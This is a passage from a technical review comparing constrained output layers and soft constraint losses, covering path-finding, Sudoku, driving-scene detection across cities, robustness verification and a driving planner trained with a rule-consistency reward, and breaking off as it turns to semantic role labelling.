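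| Task | Method | Exact match (%) | Hamming score (%) | Valid outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warcraft, 12×12 | Plain network | 55.0 | 97.7 | 56.9 |
| | Semantic loss | 59.4 | 97.7 | 61.2 |
| | SPL | 78.2 | 96.3 | 100 |
| Routes, 4×4 | Plain network | 5.6 | 85.9 | 7.0 |
| | Semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| | Semantic loss with entropy term | 30.1 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| | SPL | 37.6 | 88.5 | 100 |
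| Sushi rankings | Plain network | 1.0 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
| | Semantic loss | 15.0 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| | Semantic loss with entropy term | 18.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 |
| | SPL | 20.8 | 72.4 | 100 |

SPL's 100% validity is guaranteed by construction, while the other validity figures are measured. The entropy term pushes the network to concentrate its probability on a few valid answers.

The semantic loss raised the share of valid routes by 68 points on the 4×4 grids but by only four on the Warcraft maps. Ahmed and colleagues don't explain the difference. ResNet-18 may already output valid paths on nearly all its training maps. The semantic loss would then be close to zero throughout training and have almost no effect on the weights, even though the network still outputs invalid paths on new maps. The paper doesn't report validity on the training maps, so this is a guess. If it's right, it would be a problem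 for soft losses under distribution shift, where the mistakes also appear on inputs not used in training.

SPL has the best exact match on Warcraft but the worst Hamming score. The plain network's Hamming score of 97.7% means about six wrong links per map. Since 55% of its maps have no wrong links, the rest average about 13. SPL's wrong maps average about 45. Two routes that share no links differ in at least 44, so when SPL misses the lowest-cost route, it usually seems to return a completely different one. Ahmed and colleagues report that these alternatives cost nearly as little as the best route, but they support this with example maps and give no cost figures.

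They also compared SPL with an earlier constrained layer on 12 datasets whose labels form a hierarchy, such as "a cat is an animal". Both layers guarantee valid outputs, but SPL had a significantly better exact match on 11 of the datasets. On images of diatoms, a kind of microscopic algae, exact match was 58.7% with SPL and 48.2% with the earlier layer.

To keep the constraint manageable in the Warcraft setup, Ahmed and colleagues allowed only paths shorter than 29, a limit they took from the training maps. Under distribution shift, a new map's cheapest path could be too winding to fit this limit, and SPL would then give the correct answer a probability of zero.

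### How CASPER compiles the rules

CASPER, the layer by Konathala and colleagues, works with variables that take one of several values, such as "the tile the route occupies at step 5". Each rule is a signed clause, which uses "or" to join statements of the form "this variable has a value in this set". The user orders the variables, and the software compiles the rules once, offline, working backwards from the last variable.

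Suppose a route has to reach a goal G in two moves. The first move leads to tile A or tile B. The only way on from A is to C, a dead end, and the only way on from B is to G. Two of the rules are:

- The first tile is B, or the second tile is C. (This is "if A, then C" written as a clause.)
- The second tile is G.

The second tile can't be both C and G, so the first rule can hold only if the first tile is B. Compilation adds this conclusion as a new rule about the first tile. It uses an inference rule called signed resolution, which combines two clauses about the same variable Y:

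(Y in S) or φ, together with (Y in S′) or φ′, gives (Y in both S and S′) or φ or φ′

Here φ and φ′ are the parts of the clauses that concern other variables. If S and S′ share no value, the first part of the result is impossible, which leaves "φ or φ′" as a rule about only the earlier variables. The software does this for every group of clauses whose sets share no value, then moves back to the previous variable.

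When the network runs, the layer processes the variables in order. Suppose the network scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.3 for the first tile, but the compiled rule permits only B. The layer then makes the smallest change, measured by squared distance, that gives B the higher score. Both scores move to 0.5, with B's very slightly higher. For the second tile, the layer then permits only G. If several values are permitted, the layer picks the one the network scored highest.

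To save time, CASPER uses a shortcut to calculate how much to change the scores. Suppose the only permitted value scores 0.1 and the others score 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15. The smallest change averages the 0.1 and the 0.6, giving 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. The shortcut averages the permitted value with every value that scored higher, so all four become about 0.25. Konathala and colleagues prove that both methods select the same value, but the shortcut can flatten the scores, which makes them a poorer guide to the network's confidence.

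The layer can give every variable a permitted value for any image. Suppose it reached a variable with no permitted value. Then the clauses that its earlier choices had left unsatisfied would restrict the variable to sets with no value in common. But compilation had already turned that group of clauses into a rule about the earlier variables. The earlier choices satisfied that rule, so they must have satisfied at least one of the clauses, which contradicts the assumption that all of them were unsatisfied.

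Compilation can still take too long. The time it takes grows exponentially with the number of earlier variables that the rules, including those added during compilation, connect to any one variable. For a path rule written in terms of neighbouring tiles, that number grows with the width of the grid. Konathala and colleagues avoid this by describing the route as a walk, with one variable per step and the rule that each tile must be next to the previous one. Each variable then depends on only one earlier variable, whatever the size of the map. A walk can cross itself, so they remove any loops afterwards, which leaves a valid path. They describe CASPER as fully automated once the constraints are specified, but finding a specification that compiles took some ingenuity here.

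### Valid paths and cheap paths

Konathala and colleagues compared CASPER with exact methods and three approximate ones, Scallop, DeepSoftLog and CTSketch. In the path-finding experiment, all three approximate methods apply the constraint only through the training loss, so they count as soft losses here. The table gives the percentages of test maps where the predicted path is valid, where its total weight is the minimum, and where its total weight is at most 10% above the minimum.

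| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Cheapest, 12×12 | Within 10%, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Cheapest, 30×30 | Within 10%, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Scallop | 66.1 | 63.6 | 65.5 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| CTSketch | 62.8 | 60.4 | 62.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | 84.2 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
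| CASPER | 100 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 100 | 12.1 | 40.5 |

On the small maps, the soft losses raised validity by less than six percentage points, consistent with the four-point gain Ahmed and colleagues found for the semantic loss. On the large maps, they did no better than the plain network. The plain network's Hamming score fell only from 98.3% on the small maps to 97.5% on the large ones, but its share of valid paths fell from 62.5% to 6.4%.

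CASPER's paths are always valid, but on the large maps nearly 60% of them cost over 10% more than the best route. This may be partly because the layer takes the highest-scoring permitted tile at each step and never goes back, so a promising start can commit it to a long stretch of forest. Still, CASPER found the lowest-cost route more than twice as often as any other method.

Most of CASPER's benefit came from correcting the network's output. When Konathala and colleagues added it to a trained network without retraining, the combined system found the minimum-weight path on 78.3% of the small maps, compared with 78.7% when they trained the network with CASPER. This suggests that SPL's gain in 2022 also came more from ruling out broken paths than from modeling correlations between links.

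SPL timed out in these experiments, even on 12×12 maps, where Ahmed and colleagues had run it successfully. Konathala and colleagues gave SPL the step-by-step walk rule and stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used a rule about links and capped the path length. The timeout therefore shows only that SPL was too slow with this encoding and time limit. In its original setup, SPL matched the correct path exactly on 78.2% of maps, compared with 73.9% for CASPER, although the two figures come from separate experiments and CASPER's clear advantage is on larger maps.

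Larger maps make the problem harder, but these experiments don't test distribution shift, because Konathala and colleagues trained a new network for each map size, on 10,000 maps, and tested it on 1,000 more of the same size. They didn't test a network trained on small maps with large ones, or any network with unfamiliar terrain graphics. CASPER's paths would still be valid on such maps, but no one has measured their cost.

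The comparison also leaves out a practical alternative, in which a network estimates the weight of each tile and passes the estimates to an ordinary shortest-path algorithm that always returns a valid path. Konathala and colleagues call this a strong, task-specific option but exclude it because the algorithm, not the network, chooses the route.

### Digit sums and Sudoku

In the first arithmetic task, a network reads a set of handwritten digits and predicts their total. The constraint is that the digits it reads add up to the total it predicts. Konathala and colleagues again trained a separate network for each problem size. The other exact methods, including SPL and CCN+, finished only when there were two digits, while CASPER ran with 1,024.

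However, its accuracy on the total fell steeply as the number of digits grew, from 95.9% with two digits to 84.5% with 16, 52.9% with 64, 11.8% with 256 and 2.4% with 1,024. The constraint makes the total agree with the digits as read, so one misread digit usually makes the total wrong. With 16 digits and no constrained layer, the network predicted the right total only 4.3% of the time. Adding CASPER afterwards in effect replaces the network's guess with the sum of the digits as read. This raised accuracy to 84.0%, almost exactly the chance of reading all 16 digits correctly at the network's accuracy of 98.9% per digit.

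Like CASPER, CTSketch, Scallop and DeepSoftLog produce consistent totals by construction in this task, because they add up the predicted digits with ordinary arithmetic. CTSketch came close to CASPER's accuracy at every size, scoring 82.4% for 16 digits and 2.3% for 1,024. DeepSoftLog added two 100-digit numbers correctly 28.0% of the time, compared with 13.8% for CASPER.

The Sudoku system has four stages. One network reads the handwritten clues from images, a second fills in the board, a third blanks out doubtful cells, and a conventional logic program completes the board. Konathala and colleagues applied CASPER after the second stage. This made 66.0% of boards entirely correct at that stage, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch, the strongest scalable baseline, which had no constrained layer. After the last stage, the figures were closer, at 84.7% and 81.0%, because the logic program repairs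 many boards in both cases. With a fine-tuned language model as the board solver, the final figures were 81.8% and 80.0%.

CASPER's guarantee is also weaker on Sudoku than on the maps. Compiling the rules for a whole board is intractable, so the layer enforces "no repeated digit" separately on each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Every cell belongs to three of these groups, so a correction that fixes a row can put a duplicate in a column. The theorem covers each group separately but doesn't guarantee that the finished board is valid, and Konathala and colleagues don't report how many boards still break a rule after the layer. The training and test boards come from the same collection, and each has 31 to 42 clues.

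### What happens as constraints get tighter

Maps and puzzles have fixed rules, so they can't show how a method's performance changes as rules are added. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* presents NeSySy, a generator that creates random constraints and data that satisfy them, and lets the user set the number of clauses per variable. The paper compares a plain network with CCN+, exact repair by a MaxSAT solver that flips as few labels as possible, and a sequence model. The sequence model receives no rules and predicts the labels one at a time, conditioning each on the previous ones.

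| Clauses per variable | Violations, plain network (%) | Exact match, CCN+ | Exact match, exact repair | Exact match, sequence model | Violations, sequence model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.46 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 8.68 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4.04 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 | 0.00 |

The exact-match columns show the change in percentage points from the plain network. CCN+ and exact repair have no violations by construction.

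More rules don't always make a task harder. The plain network did worst at about two clauses per variable, because fewer clauses exclude little and more clauses leave so few admissible outputs that the network can learn them easily. Exact repair can't lower exact match, and it helped most where the plain network broke the most rules. CCN+, which trains with its layer in place, can lower exact match. It did so at four clauses per variable, although the drop was barely larger than the standard error of 1.29 points.

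NeSySy can make its data consistent by moving each invalid example to the nearest valid one. Exact repair may have had an advantage on data made this way, because it corrects predictions by the same method.

The gain from exact repair also depended on the amount of training data. At two clauses per variable, repair added 6.1 points with 400 training examples but only 1.7 with 16,000. With more examples, the plain network makes fewer mistakes for the solver to fix.

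When the outputs were real numbers, a layer that corrects them one at a time increased the average error by about 38% at two clauses per variable, and its compilation timed out with tighter constraints. But exact repair reduced the error by 3% to 5% across the whole range of constraints.

NeSySy does not yet test constraint losses, so its experiments can't show how soft losses respond to tighter rules. The sequence model is the closest substitute, since its compliance also comes entirely from training. Its outputs broke the rules in about 1% of cases or fewer, and it had the best accuracy in the table, which makes it a strong alternative to constrained layers on familiar data. But it learned the rules as patterns in its training examples, and the experiments don't test whether it still follows them when the inputs change.

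## Driving constraints in other cities, on perturbed images and at night

The Oxford experiments did not show whether driving networks still obey traffic rules away from the streets they were trained on. Researchers have since tested such networks on American streets, but measured only accuracy there. In tests on frames with slightly altered pixels and in rare conditions such as darkness and snow, they also checked whether the networks obeyed the rules.

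### American streets and a revised set of rules

Oxford is a small city with narrow streets, and the recordings made there cover a few routes at fairly low speeds. In *ROAD-Waymo*, Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024) put the same kind of road-event labels on 198,000 video frames that the self-driving car company Waymo had recorded in Phoenix, San Francisco and other US cities. They call the combined British and American data ROAD++.

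This change of location is a large shift. Americans drive on the other side of the road, their roads are wider, and the average frame from Phoenix or San Francisco shows about three times as many road users as one from Oxford. The US data contain about 30 times as many cars but fewer cyclists, and cover twice as many weather conditions. They also include more than 3,000 instances of small vehicles and emergency vehicles, which appear rarely or never in the Oxford footage.

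Khan and colleagues adapted the Oxford rules into a set of 251. Many keep the old form. One, for example, requires every emergency vehicle to be doing at least one thing from a list that includes moving, braking, stopping and turning. What changed most was the order of work. Giunchiglia and colleagues had started from finished annotations and deleted any rule that the annotations broke. Khan and colleagues wrote the rules first and then checked every annotation against them with a SAT solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together. They sent each violation back to the annotators and repeated the check four times, until no violations remained. This led to corrections in 6,276 tubes, more than a tenth of the total. (A tube is one road user followed from frame to frame.)

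The new order of work allowed the US set to include true rules that the Oxford annotations had ruled out, such as the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once. However, some Oxford boxes are mistakenly labelled as doing both. A constrained layer built from the US rules could never reproduce those labels, so a test in Oxford would count each correct refusal to predict both as an error.

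### How well detectors travel

Khan and colleagues measured the effect of a new city by training the 3D-RetinaNet detector with the I3D component on footage from one place and testing it on footage from others. The table gives f-mAP for agents, out of 100, at an overlap threshold of one half.

| Trained on | Oxford | Phoenix | San Francisco | All US footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 24.12 | 1.37 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
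| Phoenix | 6.18 | 4.09 | 5.75 | 10.64 |
| San Francisco | 10.94 | 3.09 | 10.35 | 14.42 |
| All US footage | 11.76 | 4.43 | 9.18 | 15.42 |
| Oxford and US | 26.00 | 4.65 | 11.10 | 16.62 |

The Oxford-trained detector scored 24.12 in Oxford and 1.37 in Phoenix, but most of that drop comes from the Phoenix test itself. Even the detector trained in Phoenix scored only 4.09 there, less than it scored in Oxford. Comparing 1.37 with 4.09 is fairer, and it shows that training in Oxford instead of Phoenix lowered the score by about two thirds. The equivalent reduction in San Francisco was about half.

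The scoring makes comparisons between columns risky for another reason. Every detector scored higher on the US footage as a whole than on any single part of it. This can happen when scores are averaged over labels and a label missing from one city's footage counts as zero there, but Khan and colleagues don't say whether they scored missing labels this way.

The paper concludes that accuracy falls more than threefold when a detector moves from Oxford to the US, but not when it moves the other way. The second claim holds for agents, where the US detector scored 15.42 on US footage and 11.76 in Oxford, but not for actions or locations. The same detector's score fell from 13.0 to 3.94 for actions and from 12.9 to 3.98 for locations, both more than threefold. A plausible reason is that a car looks much the same in both countries, whereas the incoming lane is on the opposite side of the picture.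 Many constraints connect an agent to an action or a location, so a detector used abroad may get the agent right and the action or location wrong.

Khan and colleagues also report video mAP, which compares whole tubes instead of single boxes. By this measure, the Oxford detector did slightly better on agents in Phoenix (3.41) than the detector trained in Phoenix (2.79), but both scores are so low that the difference is weak evidence.

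None of the detectors in this comparison had a constraint loss or a constrained layer, and Khan and colleagues report no violation rates for them. The rates are hard to guess. A detector probably gives lower scores to most labels on unfamiliar streets. As with a higher threshold in Oxford, that would mean fewer contradictions but more incomplete boxes, so the violation rate could still rise. A constrained layer would keep the rate at zero in Phoenix, but it could not add a pedestrian the detector missed, because it can only relabel boxes the detector has found.

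Khan and colleagues tried one remedy for the shift, called gradient reversal. The detector trains on labelled Oxford footage and unlabelled US footage. A second, small network learns to predict which country a frame came from using the detector's internal features, and training changes those features to make the prediction harder. This is meant to favour features common to both countries, which should work in both. The detector's accuracy was still close to that of one trained on Oxford alone.

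A constraint loss could be added to that set-up without extra annotation, since it needs only the network's outputs and the rules. Stoian and colleagues had already improved an Oxford detector by applying such a loss to unlabelled Oxford video. Khan and colleagues don't report trying this on the unlabelled US footage. Doing so would have directly tested whether rules help a detector adapt to a new country.

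### Soft losses on the US footage

They tested constraint losses only with training and test data from the US. For this experiment they used the Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses and removed the tasks of predicting combined labels, such as "car, braking", because the rules don't refer to those labels. The table shows the change in f-mAP on the validation and test footage.

| Loss | Agents, validation | Agents, test | Actions, validation | Actions, test | Locations, validation | Locations, test |
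|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints (f-mAP) | 19.05 | 19.61 | 14.80 | 16.00 | 15.31 | 15.72 |
| Gödel | +0.65 | +0.35 | +0.79 | −0.34 | +0.72 | +1.17 |
| Łukasiewicz | −0.98 | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

The gains are about as small as they were in Oxford, but the ranking has changed. In Oxford the Łukasiewicz loss did best at this overlap standard and the Gödel loss made almost no difference on average, whereas here the Gödel loss did better in five of the six columns. But it raised the score for actions on the validation footage and lowered it on the test footage. No repeated runs are reported, so it's hard to recommend one t-norm over the other. Removing the combined-label tasks seems to have mattered more than either loss. The unconstrained I3D detector scored 15.7 for agents on the validation footage when it also had to predict combined labels, and 19.05 when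 it did not.

The constraint loss made training about 2.75 times slower. Khan and colleagues consider the improvement worthwhile because it requires no extra annotation. They also say the loss lowers the risk of predictions that violate safety requirements, but they give no violation counts, either across cities or within the US data, and establish only that the annotations comply. In Oxford, the same kind of loss left the violation rate at 90% or more.

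### Proving that rules survive tiny changes to an image

Testing a network on new footage covers only the frames in that footage. Another approach is to prove that a rule holds for every image in some range. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, did this for Oxford frames from ROAD-R, with two rules about the self-driving car's own behaviour that are not among the 243:

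- If there is a red light or a car stopped in front, brake.
- Either brake or accelerate, never both.

They took one frame every two seconds and kept 3,143 in which the recorded car obeyed these rules. This removed frames in which the car moved with a red light in view, perhaps because the light was still far away. The first rule therefore always holds in the data, although it doesn't always hold in ordinary driving.

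Two small networks process each frame. One detects red lights and stopped cars, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. Manginas and colleagues trained both in the standard way, without a penalty for breaking the rules. On the held-out fifth of the frames, their accuracies were 97.2% and 96.3%. These in-distribution figures may be inflated, because the split appears to be by frame rather than by video, so a test frame could come two seconds after a training frame.

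A circuit then combines the networks' outputs into the probability that both rules hold:

P(rules hold) = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car in front)

Braking satisfies the rules whatever is ahead, but accelerating satisfies them only if there is neither a red light nor a stopped car. If the outputs are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a stopped car, the probability of satisfying the rules is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.724. The semantic loss requires this kind of calculation, but here the circuit only measures compliance and doesn't change what the networks predict.

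Every pixel value may rise or fall by up to a small amount ε, independently of the others. That gives infinitely many images for each frame, so Manginas and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges instead of single images. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must lie between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this arithmetic layer by layer turns the pixel ranges into a range for each network output. Applying it to the rule circuit then gives a range for the probability of obeying the rules. If the lower bound of that range is above 0.5, the frame counts as robust, because no permitted change to the pixels can bring the probability down to 0.5.

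The method never certifies a frame wrongly, but it can fail to certify a safe one. Suppose the ranges are 0.05 to 0.2 for a red light, 0.1 to 0.3 for a car in front, 0.1 to 0.4 for braking and 0.6 to 0.9 for accelerating. Putting the worst value of each into the formula gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.436, which is too low for a proof. But braking and accelerating always add up to 1, so they can't both have their lowest values. If braking is 0.1, accelerating is 0.9, and the probability is at least 0.604. The frame is safe, but the calculation can't certify it because it treats the two outputs as unrelated.

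These are the results for the five perturbation sizes:

| Largest change to each pixel (ε) | Test frames proved robust (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82 |
| 0.00005 | 92.68 |
| 0.0001 | 82.64 |
| 0.0005 | 6.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 |

The share is calculated over all test frames, including any where the networks break the rules on the unaltered image. Among frames where the rules hold at first, the share where they provably continue to hold may therefore be slightly higher.

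These changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such networks, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest perturbation in the table is a quarter of a step, so saving the altered frame to such a file would round it away. Most proofs had already failed at an eighth of a step.

The 0% in the last row means that the method could not rule out a violation on any frame, but some or all of those frames may still be safe. Finding out would require a search for altered images that break the rules, and Manginas and colleagues report no such search. The true share of robust frames at ε = 0.001 could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly all.

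The looseness seems to come from the networks, not the rules. Manginas and colleagues compared their method with a slower one that uses intervals for the network and exact bounds for the rule circuit. On the driving frames the two gave nearly identical results. In a separate task of adding five handwritten digits, with ε at 0.001, the interval method proved 76.67% of sums robust and the slower one 78.31%. Exact bounds take much longer to compute as circuits grow, because the extreme values occur where every input is at one end of its range, and n inputs have 2ⁿ such combinations. The published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), proves that a yes-or-no version of the problem is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, so it is probably much harder than problems in NP. The interval method takes about a tenth of a second per driving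 frame.

Image size may partly explain why the driving result is so much worse than the digit result. A driving frame has 230,400 pixel values, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in a neuron's output. Manginas and colleagues expect that training methods designed to make proofs easier would allow much larger perturbations.

Even a larger ε wouldn't cover fog or nightfall. Darkness changes most pixels together, by many brightness steps and in patterns that depend on the scene, so the image ends up far outside any range in the table. The proofs cover every image very close to a known frame, whereas a test on night footage covers a sample of images far from the known frames. Passing or failing every proof, even at ε = 0.001, therefore doesn't establish whether a network will brake correctly at night.

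A car can also pass when the detector misses a hazard. Suppose a red light is visible, but the detector assigns only 0.1 to the light and 0.1 to a car in front, and the other network assigns 0.1 to braking. The formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.83, so the car counts as obeying the rules while it drives through the light. The proof concerns agreement between the two networks and doesn't establish that either is right about the road.

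A constrained layer that enforced these two rules would make the proofs unnecessary, but it would accept the missed red light too.

### A driving model rewarded for consistency

The most direct evidence about soft training under natural shift comes from a different type of system. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built from Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text and writes text. The planner receives a view of the road, the car's state and a navigation instruction, and chooses a manoeuvre that combines steering (straight, left or right) with speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop).

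A small separate network first estimates how complex the scene is. In a simple scene, the planner outputs a manoeuvre directly. In a complex one, it first fills in a fixed form with fields for the environment, critical objects, available lanes and intended action, then chooses a manoeuvre. The form lets a program check the planner's reasoning against its choice.

That program, the validator, applies nine rules. The planner must slow down or stop if it reports an obstacle or a pedestrian in the car's path, and it must stop if it reports a red light. It may not move into a lane that it has described as blocked, or accelerate when it has marked something important as uncertain. One rule penalises stopping or slowing when the planner has reported no reason to. A car that braked all the time would break this rule, though it would satisfy the two rules in the verification study.

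Yang and colleagues first trained the planner on examples, then used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The planner produces several answers for the same scene, and each gets a reward. Training makes answers with rewards above the average for that scene more likely and the others less likely. The reward has a base part for correct manoeuvres and a well-formed answer, a logic part that includes the validator's rules, and a risk part for caution.

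Unlike the t-norm penalties, which are soft losses, this reward doesn't require differentiable rules. Like them, it guarantees nothing after training, because the validator doesn't block a manoeuvre that breaks a rule. It also has a similar weakness, because when all the answers to a training scene obey the rules, the validator's part of the reward is the same for each, and the planner learns nothing more from that part.

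Yang and colleagues measure compliance with a Logical Consistency Score:

consistency score = complex scenes that pass all nine rules / all complex scenes

Subtracting the score from 100% gives a violation rate for those scenes. Like the verification criterion, the score measures agreement within the system, so a planner that overlooks a pedestrian and accelerates can pass because it never reported the pedestrian. To check the validator, two annotators separately judged the consistency of 585 outputs from three methods of producing training annotations. The validator agreed with the annotators on 96.2% of the outputs.

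### What the reward did on familiar data

The main test used 574 scenes, 428 of them complex, from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving. The training data came from other recordings in the same benchmark, so these results are in-distribution.

| Training | Consistency score (%) | Planning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL before driving training | 72.20 | 17.77 |
| Trained on examples | 62.15 | 70.73 |
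| Examples, then base reward | 71.50 | 75.61 |
| With logic reward added | 96.96 | 79.27 |
| With risk reward added as well | 97.20 | 80.14 |

Planning accuracy is the share of scenes in which both parts of the manoeuvre are right.

Adding the logic reward raised the consistency score from 71.50% to 96.96%, and the number of scenes with violations fell from 122 to 13. This was a far larger effect than any t-norm loss achieved on driving data. Planning accuracy also rose by 3.66 points. Some improvement in consistency was to be expected, because the validator that calculates the score also supplied part of the reward, though the planner was trained on different scenes from those in the test.

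The rules may not account for all of the improvement. The logic reward also depends on how accurately the planner describes the scene, and the planner's F1 score for this, which penalises both missed objects and false reports, rose from 77.68% to 90.34%. A planner that describes a scene correctly is more likely to produce a description that fits the right manoeuvre, and Yang and colleagues don't separate this effect from that of the rules.

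A model can score high on consistency and still drive very badly. Training on examples alone raised planning accuracy by 53 points but lowered consistency by 10. Before this training, the model usually chose the wrong manoeuvre, but its choice matched its description more often. Reinforcement learning without the initial examples also produced high consistency (85.75%) and low planning accuracy (42.51%).

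### At night, in snow and among road signs

Yang and colleagues assembled six sets of scenes from outside NAVSIM to represent unfamiliar conditions, and used them only for testing. Each set has 96 to 108 scenes. The construction-zone and traffic-sign sets come from public datasets, and the other four come from private recordings. The last column of the table below gives the share of complex scenes that the first network misclassified as simple.

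| Test scenes | Consistency score (%) | Planning accuracy (%) | Complex scenes missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, for comparison | 97.20 | 80.14 | 6.65 |
| Night driving | 88.47 | 71.26 | 19.84 |
| Low visibility in rain or snow | 80.92 | 59.72 | 33.76 |
| Construction zones | 89.12 | 66.84 | 16.73 |
| Complex intersections | 87.52 | 69.38 | 20.46 |
| Dense urban interactions | 86.18 | 68.71 | 21.18 |
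| Traffic-sign reasoning | 78.84 | 56.88 | 38.62 |
| Average of the six | 85.18 | 65.47 | 25.10 |

Compliance fell in all six sets. On average, the planner broke a rule in about 15% of complex scenes, compared with 3% on NAVSIM. Violations therefore became roughly five times as common, while wrong manoeuvres became less than twice as common, rising from about 20% of scenes to 35%. The planner had learned to follow the rules very reliably on data like its training data, but nothing guaranteed that it would do so on other data, and it followed them less reliably when the source changed.

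Night was one of the milder shifts, at 88.47% consistency and 71.26% accuracy. The planner's training data probably included night scenes, since Yang and colleagues list night-time, bad weather and construction zones among the features of complex training scenes. The shift therefore comes more from the source of the footage, and perhaps the difficulty of the scenes, than from darkness. Rain and snow did more damage, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they hide small obstacles and blur lane boundaries. Traffic signs did the most damage, perhaps because they are small and often lie outside the strip of road that the system treats as important.

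For these six sets, Yang and colleagues report results only for the planner trained with the full reward, so we can't tell how much of its consistency comes from that reward. A planner trained with the base reward alone might have scored 60% or 85% at night.

The rewarded planner's worst score on unfamiliar scenes, 78.84%, is still higher than the base-reward planner's 71.50% on familiar ones, which hints at a lasting benefit. If the base-reward planner's score also fell under shift, the reward must have helped. But its score may not have fallen, because most of the rules apply only when the planner reports something, such as an obstacle or a blocked lane. In snow it may report fewer obstacles and so have fewer rules to break. Poor perception could then raise the consistency score while making the driving more dangerous.

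The planner doesn't fill in the form for complex scenes that the first network mistakes for simple ones, so those scenes have no stated reasoning to check. In the traffic-sign set, the first network missed 38.62% of the complex scenes, yet only about 21% of complex scenes failed the validator. Either many of the missed scenes counted as passes, or Yang and colleagues had the planner fill in the form for every complex scene when they calculated the score. They don't explain which. If missed scenes can pass without any reasoning, the scores under shift are too high, especially where the first network did worst.

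The sets are also small. With about 100 scenes, chance can move a score near 88% by about six points either way, so the consistency scores for night driving, construction zones and complex intersections are indistinguishable. The gap between NAVSIM and the average of the six is too large for chance to explain. The exact percentages are puzzling, because no whole number of correct answers out of 96 to 108 gives 71.26%. They may be averages over several runs, although Yang and colleagues don't mention repeated runs for this test.

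According to the paper, these sets are targeted tests, and broader generalisation remains to be shown. The planner also outputs only the names of manoeuvres, so the results don't show how a car under its control would drive.

### The comparison that nobody has run

None of these studies compares a soft method with a constrained layer on the same shifted inputs. The six sets assembled by Yang and colleagues would be a good place to start, since the validator already exists. One could test the planner with and without the logic reward, then repeat both tests with the validator replacing any manoeuvre that breaks a rule with the best one that doesn't. As long as the rules always allow some manoeuvre, the corrected versions would have no violations by construction, but it is unknown how often they would choose the right manoeuvre. In rain or snow, where the planner's description of the scene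 is often wrong, forcing its action to match that description might help or do harm.

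## Semantic role labelling: trained on newswire, tested on fiction

The driving studies do not settle whether a soft loss still reduces violations once the data change. Language researchers have tested this in semantic role labelling, where a network reads a sentence and marks, for each verb, who did what to whom.

### Roles and rules

*Introduction to the CoNLL-2005 Shared Task* (Carreras and Màrquez, 2005) gives an example from a newspaper: "to attract younger listeners, Radio Free Europe intersperses the latest in Western rock groups". The arguments of the verb "attract" are "Radio Free Europe" (A0, the attractor) and "younger listeners" (A1, the thing attracted). For "intersperses", "Radio Free Europe" is again A0, "the latest in Western rock groups" is A1, and "to attract younger listeners" is the purpose.

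The labels A0 to A5 are core roles, and their meaning depends on the verb. A resource called PropBank lists the core roles that each sense of a verb can take. Purpose, time, place and ten other labels are adjuncts, which any verb can take.

Three constraints follow from these definitions:

- Unique roles: each core role occurs at most once per verb. A network that marks both "Radio Free Europe" and "younger listeners" as A0 of "attract" breaks this rule.
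- No partial overlap: the arguments of two verbs are either nested or separate. "Younger listeners" lies wholly inside the purpose of "intersperses", which is fine, but an argument running from "listeners" to "Europe" would cut across it.
- Dictionary roles: a verb takes only the core roles in its PropBank entry. If the entry lists A0 and A1, the network may not predict A3.

The network gives every word a tag, such as B-A0 for the first word of an A0, I-A0 for each later word and O for a word outside any argument. The tags must also form a valid sequence, so an I-A0 can't follow an O. The main role-labelling systems from 2017 to 2020 discussed here use a decoder that returns only valid sequences, so even their "unconstrained" baselines enforce this rule, though they can still break the three rules above.

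### One training set, two test sets

The CoNLL-2005 data suit the question because they include a distribution shift by design. Models train on about 40,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal. One test set comes from a different section of the same newspaper and has 5,267 verbs to label. The other has 804 verbs from three samples of general fiction in the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts. PropBank's annotators labelled both test sets, and the same rules apply to each.

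By Carreras and Màrquez's counts, sentences average 17 words and punctuation marks in the Brown fiction and 23 in the financial news, and phrases of direction ("down the stairs") make up four times as large a share of the arguments in Brown. A standard parser, which works out a sentence's grammatical structure, also did worse on the fiction, scoring 80.84 compared with 88.25 on the newspaper test.

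These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted arguments that are correct) and recall (the share of true arguments found). An argument counts as correct here only if its role and all its words match the annotation.

### Soft losses that carried over to fiction

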